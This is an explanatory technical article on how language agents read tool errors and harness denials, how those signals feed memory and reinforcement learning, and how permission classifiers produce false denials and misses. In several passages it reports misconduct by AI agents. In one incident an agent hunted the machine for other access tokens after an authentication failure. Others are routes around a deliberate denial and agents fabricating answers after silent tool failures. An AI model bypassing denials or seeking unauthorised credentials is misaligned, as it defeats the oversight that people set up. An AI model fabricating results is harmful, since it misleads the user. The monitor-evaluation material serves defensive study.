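# How language agents learn from tool errors and denied actions

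## How a language agent gets feedback from its environment

A language agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools and reading the results. The tools can be a command line, a web browser, a company's booking system or anything else that a program can operate, and the results are a mix of text and codes. A command returns an exit code when it finishes, a web service returns a three-digit status code, and a security check may refuse an action. Researchers and companies use these results to improve agents by showing the model an error while it works, saving a written lesson for the next task, or training the model on many attempts.

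A tool call can fail because of a *fault* or a *denial*. In a fault, a permitted call fails for a technical reason, such as a missing file or a dropped network connection. In a denial, a person, access rule, service or operating system blocks the call. Trying another way makes sense after most faults but is often wrong after a denial. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's internal incident log in which an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking for permission, began searching the machine's settings and configuration files for other access tokens.

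### One task through the loop

The model only produces text. A program around it, the *harness*, runs the tool calls and writes the results into the model's context, the text the model takes as input. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists sandboxes, memory, permission boundaries and feedback channels among the things a harness supplies.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the feedback cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model a prompt with the user's request, a list of the available tools and a description of the sandbox, including which folders the agent may write to and when it should ask the user. The model returns either a message or a tool call. If it returns a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a message to the user.

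Suppose a user asks such an agent to repair a failing test in a small Python project. The model first replies with a call to the shell tool, a structured object with fields for the command, the working directory and a time limit. The harness starts the test runner, which prints an error trace and ends with exit code 1. According to *The Codex CLI Agent Loop Explained* (Vaughan, 2026), Codex appends the printed output, the error output and the exit code to the history. Whatever the harness returns after a call is the *observation*. Nothing has gone wrong with the agent's work so far, because the test does fail and the runner reported it correctly.

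The trace includes a dates module, so the model writes a command to read `src/dates.py`. The exit code is 1 again, but this time it indicates a fault, and the error output reads "No such file or directory". The model lists the folder, finds the file one level down, edits it and runs the full test suite. One of the tests waits for a database that is not running. After two minutes the time limit expires and the harness kills the process, so the model receives a notice from the harness instead of the test runner's result. The model then runs only the relevant test file.

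That test still fails, because Python is loading an old copy of the module from a folder called `build`. The model writes `rm -rf build`, which deletes the folder without asking for confirmation. Harnesses tend to treat a call like this differently from the earlier ones. Fu and colleagues describe three tiers: read-only actions, edits and tests inside an isolated workspace, and destructive or far-reaching actions that a person must approve. This project's owner has installed an automatic check like the one that Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Before running a command, the harness passes it to a small script. The script finds `rm -rf` and returns the decision "deny" with the reason "Destructive command blocked by hook". Claude Code then blocks the call and shows the model the reason.

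`rm` never ran, so it returned no exit code. The model leaves the folder alone, sets Python to load the source directory first, and gets a passing test with exit code 0. Its closing message mentions the stale folder so that the user can deal with it. If the folder held only files that the next build would regenerate, and the user would gladly have deleted them, the check produced a *false denial*, meaning a denial of an action that was permitted or harmless. The observation would have contained no sign that the denial was false.

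One complete attempt of this kind, with all its calls and observations, is a *rollout*.

### The status signals

A *status signal* is a machine-readable report of how a call ended. An agent of any ambition will meet at least the following.

| Signal | Who issues it | Typical values |
|---|---|---|
| Exit code | The program that ran | 0 for success, another number for failure |
| Permission error | The operating system | "Permission denied" on opening a protected file |
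| HTTP status code | A web service | 404 not found, 403 forbidden, 429 too many requests, 500 server error |
| Error flag of the Model Context Protocol | A tool server | `isError`, true or false |
| Harness denial | The harness, acting on a rule, a classifier or a person's answer | "deny", usually with a reason |

Exit codes give little detail about why a command failed. The standard command for printing a file returns 1 both when the file is missing and when the operating system refuses access to it, so an agent needs the error text to tell the fault from the denial. The same code can also mean different things in different programs. The test runner pytest returns 2 when somebody interrupts a run, while a Claude Code hook script returns 2 to block the agent's call, and the model sees the script's error output as the reason.

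The Model Context Protocol is an open standard for offering tools to agents through servers. Its specification page *Tools* (2026) distinguishes protocol errors from tool execution errors. A protocol error means that the request itself was bad, for instance because it named a tool that does not exist. The server answers with an error object and a code such as −32602. A tool execution error covers failures of an outside service, unacceptable values and broken business rules. The server returns it as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true and a text such as "Invalid departure date: must be in the future." Under the specification, harnesses should show tool execution errors to the model and may show it protocol errors. However, *Errors* in the protocol's developer documentation describes a protocol error as one that the model never sees.

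An accepted amendment to the standard, *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, describes what happened when servers reported a bad date as a protocol error. The code editor Cursor would typically send a flight-booking tool a date in 2024, fail, and send the same call three times, because the harness did not pass the explanation to the model. The amendment moved all such validation failures into the category of errors that is passed to the model. The reasoning is hard to dispute, since a model cannot correct an error that never enters its context, but the amendment gave no measurements to support its prediction of higher completion rates.

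Neither of the protocol's two lists has an entry for a denial, although the same specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call. Harness makers therefore handle denials in their own ways. Claude Code has separate internal events for calls that succeed, calls that fail and calls that its "auto mode" denies. In that mode, a second model serves as a classifier and reviews the riskier calls in place of the user. Anthropic says the working model receives the denial as a tool result, with an instruction to find a safer path and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the model and escalates to a person. In a sample of 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones, so false denials are rare per call but should be expected over many long sessions.

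Such denials have become routine. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announces that the mode is now on for everyone on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans unless they switch it off. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that one engineering team, by its own count, found a denial in roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026. This figure comes from a vendor's customer story, and other teams' rates could be quite different.

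A program can act on a status signal without interpreting it. A harness can count exit codes or branch on an HTTP 429, but it cannot do this reliably with free text. Free text usually holds the useful detail, such as which file, line or argument was involved. The two arrive together, and sometimes the status signal is embedded in the text. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* shows a failed weather lookup in which the HTTP code 500 appears only inside the error message, next to a single optional true-or-false flag.

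Fu and colleagues argue that compiler diagnostics, test results and timeouts are reproducible enough to guide an agent, and that written critique from a person or another model should interpret these signals rather than replace them. Timeouts are somewhat less reproducible than this suggests, because the same test suite may time out only when the machine is busy.

Unlike the feedback on each action, a final task score is one number for the whole rollout, and the two may not match. The agent in the example ran into a missing file, a timeout and a denial but still repaired the test. Another agent could run ten commands that all exit with code 0 and repair the wrong function.

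### Three places where learning can happen

An agent can use feedback most immediately within its current context. Each new prompt in Codex begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the failed read of `src/dates.py` stays in the prompt at later steps and the model can avoid repeating it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude will try two or three corrected versions of an invalid call before apologising to the user. The effect is quick but temporary, because Codex replaces the history with a shorter version when a conversation passes a set length, and the next task starts without that history.

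Feedback can outlast a task if it is saved to memory. After the timeout, the harness or the model could save a note that this project's full test suite needs a database. The next agent to open the project would have the note in its context and could skip the two-minute wait. This doesn't change the model, and a person can read, correct or delete the note.

The third place is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model trained on thousands of rollouts with missing files may learn to list a folder before guessing a path, in any project and without a note to remind it. Nobody can delete a single bad habit from the weights, so there is good reason to be more careful about what the model is trained on.

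*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division and illustrates it with a coding agent. The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages and revises its patch. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and fine-tune the model on them, so the same error message is used for both revision and training. The survey treats memory as an extension of learning within a task. For tool errors, it makes more sense to keep memory separate, because a stored lesson can remain after the circumstances that made it true have changed.

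Each of the three has an early landmark. ReAct (Yao et al., 2022) introduced a format in which a model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls, and most agent loops still resemble it. Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023) had the model write a comment on its own failure and store it for the next attempt. Tayal and colleagues credit it with solving 91% of HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. RLEF (Gehring et al., 2024) showed how reinforcement learning could update a model's weights so that it makes better use of the results of running its code.

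### Policy, reward and GRPO

A model's *policy* is its rule for choosing the next action. It assigns a probability to each possible tool call or message, given everything in the context. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), by the Klear Team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, writes the probability of a tool call as the probability of the tool's name multiplied by the probability of each argument in turn. If a model gives the shell tool a probability of 0.9 and then gives the command that reads `src/dates.py` a probability of 0.2, it will make that call 18% of the time. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of actions that led to a high *reward*, a number that scores the result.

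The Klear Team trained an 8-billion-parameter model to use tools and write code. In the simplest version of its method, a rollout earns 1 if its format is correct and the task is complete, and 0 otherwise. The environment checks completion by comparing a database with the expected state or by running test cases. The model receives tool errors as text, and an error affects the reward only through what the model does next.

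To turn rewards into changes of the policy, the team used a version of *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a method from 2024 that scores each rollout against others on the same task. The model attempts one task $G$ times. Rollout $i$ has reward $R_i$, and its *advantage* is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is the average reward of the $G$ attempts and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards.

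If two of eight attempts at the failing test succeed, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successful attempts more likely and those in the other six less likely. Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, gets +1.62 and −0.54, which changes the size of the step but not its direction. Successes get a larger advantage when they are rarer. If only one of the eight attempts succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and each failure gets about −0.38.

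GRPO limits the size of each update so that a few lucky rollouts don't change the policy too much. For each token, or word fragment, that the model wrote, it multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, clipping the ratio to a narrow band around 1. If the upper limit were 1.2, a token in a successful rollout could gain credit as its probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12, but none for any further rise in that update.

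In this basic form, all the tokens in a rollout share one advantage. If the test eventually passes, the wrong guess at `src/dates.py` gets the same +1.73 as the correct edit. So would a command that deleted the `build` folder another way after the hook had refused `rm -rf`. A reward based only on the test is the same whether or not the agent bypassed the hook.

The model learns nothing from a group of eight attempts if they all fail or all succeed. Every reward then equals the mean, so the numerator of every advantage is zero. The standard deviation is zero too, so programmers have to guard against dividing by it, and training software sets every advantage to zero. The failed attempts may contain dozens of error messages that show what went wrong, but the formula doesn't use them. Learning from such a group requires a signal other than the final score.

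## Recording failures and sorting them by cause

To learn from a failed call, an agent or its developers need to know what went wrong, but the status signal alone is often not enough to determine this. The harness handles every call and result, so it is the natural place to collect the missing details.

### What a usable record holds

A record of a failure starts with the tool's name, the exact arguments and an identifier for the call. Harnesses need the identifier because they often run several calls at once. Joshi (2026) explains in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that if a harness matches results to calls by order of arrival, and the second call finishes first, the harness records that call's result under the first call. The record also needs the error's raw code and full text, saved before anything shortens or rewords them.

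The next field records who or what issued the signal. Joshi, who wrote the catalogue while building a desktop harness called Crewroom, lists 13 ways a tool call can end. Five are refusals, which come from a spending or time limit, an extension, the current permission mode, a built-in guard, or a permission decision by a rule or a person. If the user presses Stop while an approval request is open, the ending looks like a refusal but isn't one, because nobody answered the request.

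A failure record needs separate fields for whether the call ran and whether it changed anything, because a program can start, reject its arguments and change nothing. A compound operation can also complete only some of its steps, and *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) notes that a web service may still return HTTP 200, the code for success, when this happens. Both fields therefore need an "unknown" value, and the field for changes also needs "partly".

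The last field records whether a retry is safe. An operation is *idempotent* if doing it several times has the same intended effect as doing it once. Under the HTTP specification, published by the RFC Editor, reading (GET), replacing (PUT) and deleting (DELETE) are idempotent. POST, which services commonly use to place an order or send a message, is not. A client should not repeat a POST automatically unless it can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the original never took effect. "Safe" here means only that a retry won't duplicate the effect. It is still wrong to repeat a delete that a service has refused, even though the retry is safe in this sense.

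The harness has to write part of the record before the call starts, or a crash could leave no record of an email that has already been sent. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program, LeanGuard, that checks every tool call against access rules before it runs. LeanGuard records a reservation before it sends an approved call, then marks the outcome as successful, failed or unknown. An operation that the rules allow only once counts as used as soon as it is reserved. If the outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place and the call is not retried automatically.

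Joshi tested a similar rule by killing Crewroom four seconds into a 30-second command. In all three runs, the log contained the call, and after the restart the model received a notice that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. Crewroom also gives this notice for calls that had not started before a crash, which leads the agent to make an unnecessary but harmless check.

### Seven causes

The classification below sorts failures by what the agent should do next.

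| Cause | What happened | Right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | The tool doesn't exist, or the arguments don't fit its definition | Correct the call from the tool's definition, and ask the user for any value that nobody supplied |
| Unmet precondition | The call is well formed, but the current state rules it out | Read the state again, then change it if the task allows, or change the plan |
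| Wrong order of steps | A required earlier step is missing | Do that step, then repeat the call |
| Temporary fault | A permitted call failed for a reason that is likely to pass | Wait, then retry a limited number of times if a retry is safe |
| Missing resource | A file, command or database entry is not where the call looked for it | Search for it, and report it if it isn't there |
| Denial | A person, access rule, service or operating system refused the call | Don't pursue the same effect another way; ask someone who can give permission, or go on with the rest of the task |
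| Outcome unknown | The call may have taken effect, but no result came back | Check the state before repeating anything |

Older classifications tend to cover only the model's own mistakes. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, lists the seven types from a 2024 study called ToolScan: too few calls, redundant calls, invented function names, invalid formatting, and wrong argument names, types or values. Most of these are malformed calls. The list is useful for finding a model's weak points, but it doesn't cover overloaded servers or refusals. The synthesis also cites NoisyToolBench, a study of unclear instructions, which found that models tend to make up a plausible value when the user leaves out a required one. An automatic check can catch a missing date but not an invented one, so the agent sometimes has to ask the user a question after a malformed call.

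Another option is to sort failures by whether a retry helps. In the test environment of *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), retries succeed half the time after a timeout, but never after a permission error or a missing file error. An agent can use this distinction to decide when to stop retrying, but not whether to look for another way to do the task, because missing files and permission errors fall into the same group.

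An unmet precondition concerns the present state, while a wrong order of steps concerns what the agent has done so far. Sankar and colleagues contrast cancelling a flight that has already departed with cancelling one before looking up its details. A similar distinction applies to coding agents. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a harness that enforces an order of steps by blocking edits to a file until the model has read it in the current session. The harness also compares fingerprints of the file's content to detect whether another program has changed the file since the model read it. If so, the agent's information is out of date and it has to read the file again.

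These checks refuse calls, so they could be mistaken for denials. A workable test is whether the agent can meet the condition itself by taking the step the check is meant to prompt, such as reading the file. If only someone else can lift the refusal, by giving consent or granting access, it counts as a denial.

### Codes with more than one meaning

Under the RFC Editor's HTTP specification, a 401 response means that the request lacked valid credentials. The client may retry with new credentials, but if it receives the same challenge again, it should show the response to the user. For an agent, a 401 can be a temporary fault, such as an expired token that the harness can renew, or a denial. The specification doesn't settle which of a user's passwords an agent is entitled to use, so "new credentials" should mean ones that the user has provided for this purpose.

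An HTTP 403 response means that the server understood the request but refuses to carry it out. The client should not automatically repeat the request with the same credentials, and different credentials may not help, because the refusal may have nothing to do with them. Unless the response text points to another cause, an agent should treat a 403 as a denial.

An HTTP 404 error can mean that a resource is missing or that access is forbidden, because a server may return 404 instead of 403 to hide a forbidden resource. If the resource is missing, the code doesn't show whether the absence is temporary. Whatever the cause, it is reasonable for an agent to check the spelling and list the parent folder, but not to try the same address from a different account.

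*Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) defines **HTTP 429** as the response to a client that has sent too many requests in a given time. An optional `Retry-After` header gives the waiting time. The standard lets the server count requests per resource, across the whole server or across several servers, so an agent that receives a 429 at one address can't assume that another address on the same site will accept its requests.

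The wait before a retry can succeed varies widely, but Joshi found that language model providers can use the same status code for a brief overload, a rate limit of about a minute and an exhausted weekly allowance. A harness that searches the error text for phrases such as "try again in" will treat the weekly limit as a short one and keep retrying for minutes.

**HTTP 5xx** codes place the problem on the server's side, but not all of them are temporary. A 503 indicates overload or maintenance, so a retry after a wait may succeed. A 501 means that the server doesn't support the requested method at all, so a retry is pointless. An intermediary returns a 502 when the server behind it sends an invalid response, and a 504 when that server doesn't respond in time. The server may still have completed the request, so after a POST both codes belong under "outcome unknown". A 500 after a POST belongs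 there too, because it covers any unexpected condition, including one that arose after the server had saved the change.

**Exit codes 126 and 127.** According to *Exit Status* in GNU's Bash manual, 127 means that the shell did not find the command, and 126 means that it found the command but could not execute it. *Reserved Exit Codes*, a table in a Bash guide, lists a typing error or a wrong search path as the likely reasons for 127, so the failure is either a malformed call or a missing resource. The table attributes 126 to a permission problem or a file that is not executable. A script without the execute permission produces 126 but often runs if the agent passes it directly to the interpreter. This is a routine fix for a script in the user's own project, but it bypasses a denial if an administrator removed the permission on purpose.

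Exit codes above 128 usually mean that a signal ended the program. A forced kill, signal 9, gives 128 + 9 = 137. The code doesn't show what sent the signal, which could be the harness enforcing a time limit or an operating system that has run out of memory.

Linux prints "Permission denied" when the account running the agent lacks rights to a particular file or folder. "Read-only file system" means that no account, not even the administrator's, can write to anything on that file system, so changing a file's permissions won't help. Linux can switch a disk to read-only when it detects errors on it, so the cause can be a fault. On a sandboxed agent's machine, somebody more likely made the folder read-only deliberately, in which case the message is a denial.

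An accurate description of the sandbox in the prompt can settle whether the sandbox caused a failure. Joshi warns of a prompt that wrongly states that commands don't run in a sandbox. The model then has good reason to read "operation not permitted" as a sign that the machine is broken.

**Pipelines.** The command `pytest | tail -20` runs a test suite and prints only the last 20 lines of output. By default, Bash returns the exit code of the last program in a pipeline, so the agent gets a 0 from `tail` even if every test failed. The setting `set -o pipefail` makes the pipeline fail if any program in it fails, but it can also cause false alarms. A program such as `head` stops reading once it has enough lines, which may kill the program feeding it. The pipeline then returns 141 although nothing is wrong. The safest option is to record a separate exit code for each program, and Bash stores these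 codes in `PIPESTATUS`.

**Timeouts.** A timeout means that the caller stopped waiting, but the action may still have happened. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* describes the typical case, in which a server starts or even completes an action but its response never reaches the agent. The same can happen with local commands. In one of Joshi's runs, Crewroom reported that a command had timed out after three seconds, but the command kept running and finished.

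An agent should check whether an action took effect before repeating it. The RFC Editor's specification gives the example of a version-control program that loses its connection, checks which revisions arrived, repairs any partial changes and then resends what failed. Some services keep showing the old state for a while after a change, so an agent that finds no trace of its order should wait and check again before placing another.

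### How failures divide in practice

Sankar and colleagues counted the calls that LeanGuard stopped on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. They ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 tasks in two set-ups. In one, each denial included the broken rule and a hint, which reduced repeated attempts. LeanGuard stopped 1,702 calls in total.

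| LeanGuard's category | Calls | Typical case | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | 572 (34%) | Changing a booking without the customer's confirmation | Denial |
| Invalid invocation | 551 (32%) | Calling a tool that belongs to the customer's own device | Malformed call |
| Temporal incompatibility | 411 (24%) | Acting before establishing who the customer is | Wrong order of steps |
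| Policy prohibition | 313 (18%) | Cancelling a non-refundable ticket | Denial |
| State incompatibility | 157 (9%) | Requesting payment of a bill that is not yet overdue | Unmet precondition |

The rows add up to more than 1,702 because one call can fall into several categories. Technical faults in the link between LeanGuard and the benchmark caused another 72 stops. In the temporal category, 164 calls broke no rules except two that the team had made stricter than the benchmark's, so denying them was a mistake by the benchmark's standard.

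About two-thirds of the stopped calls were not malformed, so a classification built around bad arguments would have missed most of them. The exact shares are less likely to carry over to other agents, because the two smallest models produced 72% of the stopped calls and repeated attempts inflate the counts. The 1,702 stopped calls cover only 1,146 distinct actions. LeanGuard also counts only calls that its checks stop before they run, which leaves out most failures caused by missing files, overloaded servers and timeouts.

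The team also replayed the rollouts in which no guard was active. None of the 312 malformed calls in them had changed anything, but 14 of the 36 calls with an unmet precondition had changed the database, as had 17 of the 187 calls made in the wrong order. A log that collects only error codes would probably omit the calls that changed the database, because the tools carried them out.

### What reaches the model

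A harness often has more information about a failure than it passes to the model. For *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) read the source code of three agent hosts (programs that do the work of a harness) and found that the hosts send the model a denial in the same form as a tool error.

In the OpenAI Agents SDK, a safety check can reject a tool call with a message, which the SDK returns as the tool's output through the same code that handles tool errors. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, the SDK passes on the result's text but drops the `isError` flag. Google's Gemini CLI has an internal error type for policy violations, but the model receives only error text in the same format as for any other failed call. Codex CLI returns a call blocked by a hook as the same kind of error it uses for other tool failures.

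The wording of an error message usually shows that an action was denied. Gemini CLI's message, for example, begins "Tool execution denied by policy." But the model has to infer this from the text, and so does anyone who later turns transcripts into training data. A harness can save its internal error type in the record when it denies an action, so that people preparing the data don't have to guess, whether or not the model receives the error type.

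Joshi recommends that the text itself name whoever refused, state that the action did not take place, and use different wording when nobody refused. If a harness withdraws an approval request because the user pressed Stop, Joshi warns against reporting the call to the model as "denied, do not retry", since that would describe a prohibition nobody had issued.

### Sorting a log

Suppose an agent is publishing version 2.0.0 of a small Python project through a web service that hosts software releases. Eight of its calls go wrong, and every signal is accurate.

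| | Call | Response | Issuer | Ran? | State changed? | Retry safe? | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create_release(version=2)` | `isError`: "version must look like 2.0.0" | Tool server | No | No | Yes | Malformed call |
| 2 | `edit_file("CHANGELOG.md")` | "Read this file before editing it" | Harness | No | No | Yes | Wrong order of steps |
| 3 | `GET /releases` | HTTP 429, `Retry-After: 30` | Web service | No | No | Yes | Temporary fault |
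| 4 | `twine check dist/*` | Exit code 127, "command not found" | Shell | No | No | Yes | Missing resource |
| 5 | `POST /releases/2.0.0/publish` | HTTP 409, "release notes are empty" | Web service | No | No | Yes | Unmet precondition |
| 6 | `POST /announcements` | No reply after 60 seconds | Harness | Unknown | Unknown | No | Outcome unknown |
| 7 | `DELETE /releases/1.9.0` | HTTP 403, "maintainers only" | Web service | No | No | Yes | Denial |
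| 8 | `cp notes.html /srv/site/` | Exit code 1, "Read-only file system" | Operating system | Yes | No | Yes | Denial or fault |

The agent can fix the first three calls without help. It sends the version as "2.0.0", reads the changelog before editing it, and waits 30 seconds before requesting the list of releases again. In call 4, `twine` is a real program for checking Python packages, so the name is not a typo. The agent looks for it in the project's own environment and installs it only if the task and the access rules allow that. HTTP 409 in call 5 means that the request conflicts with the current state of the resource, and the specific conflict is given in the error text. The agent writes the release notes and publishes again.

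The announcement in call 6 may already have reached every subscriber. Nobody has forbidden resending it, but doing so could deliver it twice, so the agent first fetches the list of announcements. If the new one is missing, the agent waits and checks once more before resending.

The agent does not retry call 7, because its request to delete version 1.9.0 was denied. It leaves the old release in place and tells the user that a maintainer would have to remove it. A program that looked only at the "Retry safe?" column would send the request again, since repeating the deletion would do no further damage. The denial also covers uploading an empty file over the old release, which would have much the same effect as deleting it.

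For call 8, the code and text don't show whether the failure is a denial or a fault, so the agent checks the sandbox description in its prompt. If `/srv/site` is not among the folders the agent may write to, the message is a denial, and the agent leaves the page unpublished and tells the user. If the folder is listed, there is probably a problem with the disk or the set-up. The agent then reports a fault rather than remounting the file system, which is well outside the job of publishing a release.

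## Checking that a signal is true before learning from it

Every signal in the release log was accurate, but real logs also contain false ones. A machine-readable format only guarantees that a program can parse the signal. An exit code of 0 means that the program ended in a way its programmer counted as success, and a classifier's "deny" is a prediction that the user would object, so either can be wrong. A false signal may cause one retry during a task, but it can do lasting damage if developers store it as a lesson or train a model on it.

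### False denials

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode's classifier blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and let through 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, which were dangerous steps that agents had attempted in real sessions while trying to help. The share of denials that are correct can't be calculated from these two rates alone, because it also depends on how common dangerous actions are, which neither test measured.

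Assume that 100 of every 100,000 actions are dangerous. The classifier blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400, so only 83 of 483 denials are right. That is 17%, and the match with the miss rate is a coincidence. If 1,000 of the 100,000 actions are dangerous, 830 correct denials stand beside 396 false ones and the share rises to about 68%. In general, if $p$ is the share of actions that are dangerous, $m$ the miss rate and $f$ the false-positive rate,

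$$\text{share of denials that are correct} = \frac{p(1-m)}{p(1-m) + (1-p)f}$$

The miss rate is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Across that range, with 100 dangerous actions, the share of correct denials would still be between 15% and 19%. The false-positive rate affects that share much more. Auto mode first runs a fast filter and sends only the calls it flags to a slower check. The filter alone flags 8.5% of harmless calls and misses 6.6% of overeager ones, so under the same assumption about 1% of its flags would be correct. If a developer trained a model on those flags as examples of forbidden actions, almost all of the examples would be harmless.

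In August 2026 Anthropic reported that auto mode had blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, a miss rate of 11%, but it gave no new false-positive rate, so the 0.4% is still the latest figure. These commands were clearly dangerous, which probably made them easier to catch than the overeager actions.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic checkers of three coding agents on 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling old jobs and deleting stale branches. The last column below is calculated from their counts.

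| Agent | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Denials that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 11 of 30 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 6 of 18 (33%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 7 of 22 (32%) |

None of the three checkers blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones, so a denial on these tasks was very weak evidence that the action was out of scope. The tasks are deliberately vague, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary work. On banking and messaging tasks, the same checkers blocked about 12%, 0.7% and 13% of authorised actions.

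Much of the trouble came from unstated rules. A user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without mentioning that it may delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. The team then added one sentence naming the permitted owner, environment and component, and had the checkers judge the same recorded actions again. False blocks fell from 42% to 2% in Claude Code and from 29% to 2% in Qwen Code. Misses also fell, to between 8% and 26% across the three products.

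A checker sometimes denies an action without having judged it. When Yang and colleagues gave Claude Code's checker a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, the model refused to answer any of the 197 requests that reached the slower check. Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block, so false blocks on 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. By the definitions used so far, blocks caused by a missing verdict are faults in the checker, but a log that records only "deny" would count them as denials.

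False denials can also cluster on one kind of legitimate behaviour. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studied guardrails that look for outside influence on an agent's actions. Suppose a user asks for a transfer to Alice and the agent looks up her account number. In all 24 matched cases of this sort, the same action looked more like an attack when the value it needed came from a legitimate tool result instead of the user's message. A model trained on the resulting denials could learn to avoid looking things up.

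Anthropic says a false denial sets the agent back by a single retry, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Ahad and colleagues found worse results in a small live test of a guardrail called AttriGuard. When outside text contradicted the user, the guardrail blocked nine proposals that matched what the user had authorised, and all nine runs ended without the authorised outcome. In 12 of 13 runs where it blocked an unauthorised proposal, the agent went on to do what the user wanted. Nine runs are too few to estimate a rate, and those runs may have been going badly anyway. Still, a training process that scored runs by outcome would penalise the agent for all nine.

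### No denial is not approval

Actions that pass a check can still be unsafe, so they are unreliable examples of acceptable behaviour. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code in auto mode 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, and 115 of the 142 unsafe actions went through, a miss rate of 81.0%. Of those 115, 51 were edits to files inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without running the classifier, so nothing had checked them. Yang and colleagues took their operations tasks from this benchmark, so the two results are not fully independent.

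The classifier can also recognise a danger and allow the action anyway. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the risky step but treated something the user said as consent when it wasn't. One user said "Clean up the PR", which does not cover overwriting a branch's shared history. Codex's checker had a related problem in tests by Yang and colleagues. With the rules spelled out, it rated 76 of 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but approved 16 of those 76, usually on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible.

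A person's approval may be no better as a label. The 1,053 dangerous commands in Anthropic's August figures came from a study of 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one among ordinary permission prompts. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected the dangerous command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A log should therefore record whether a person approved an action, a classifier let it pass, or nothing checked it.

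### Failures that look like successes

*SilentProbe* (Li, Guo et al., 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job and employer. A search for `vp` at companies with "51,200" employees, the service's way of writing 51 to 200, returned 28,417 people. Changing `vp` to `vice_president` returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, exactly as many as leaving the range out, because the server had ignored it. All these calls returned HTTP 200, the status code for success. An agent may notice that an empty result is odd, but it probably won't notice anything wrong with a long list of real people at companies of the wrong size.

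The team sent slightly wrong values to services from 27 vendors. Where a tool's definition listed the permitted values or format in machine-readable form, all 111 bad calls produced an error. Where only the prose description gave them, 44 of 61 bad calls failed without an error. Twelve models then worked with such services on ordinary tasks. They noticed these silent failures in 12% of cases and never repaired them. In 41% of cases they told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Adding the permitted values to the tool's definition cut the failures from 88 of 88 attempts to none of 89. This fix is easy, but agents can't rely on tool makers to apply it. Of 721,320 parameters in public descriptions of web services, only 7.5% have their permitted values listed.

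Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, injected faults into 24 tasks for six models. The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error and in 58.8% of trials with a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the call had worked, so the 58.8% overstates how often they spotted the fault. Prompting them to check every result made no measurable difference. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and today's best models may do better. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found the same general pattern. Whether agents received an error signal accounted for almost all the variation in whether they made up an answer.

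The tool itself may not be at fault. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examines the whole chain from agent to wrapper to service, since a wrapper that cuts off a long result can make a correct answer misleading.

### Failures that the agent did not cause

A rollout can fail because of the software that runs the agent. In the tests for *Permission Denied* (2026), a version of Claude Code that did not recognise the newly released Claude Opus 5 failed before the agent received any usable reply. The researchers excluded those runs and repeated them on a newer version. Scoring the failed runs as zeros would have penalised the agent for outdated software.

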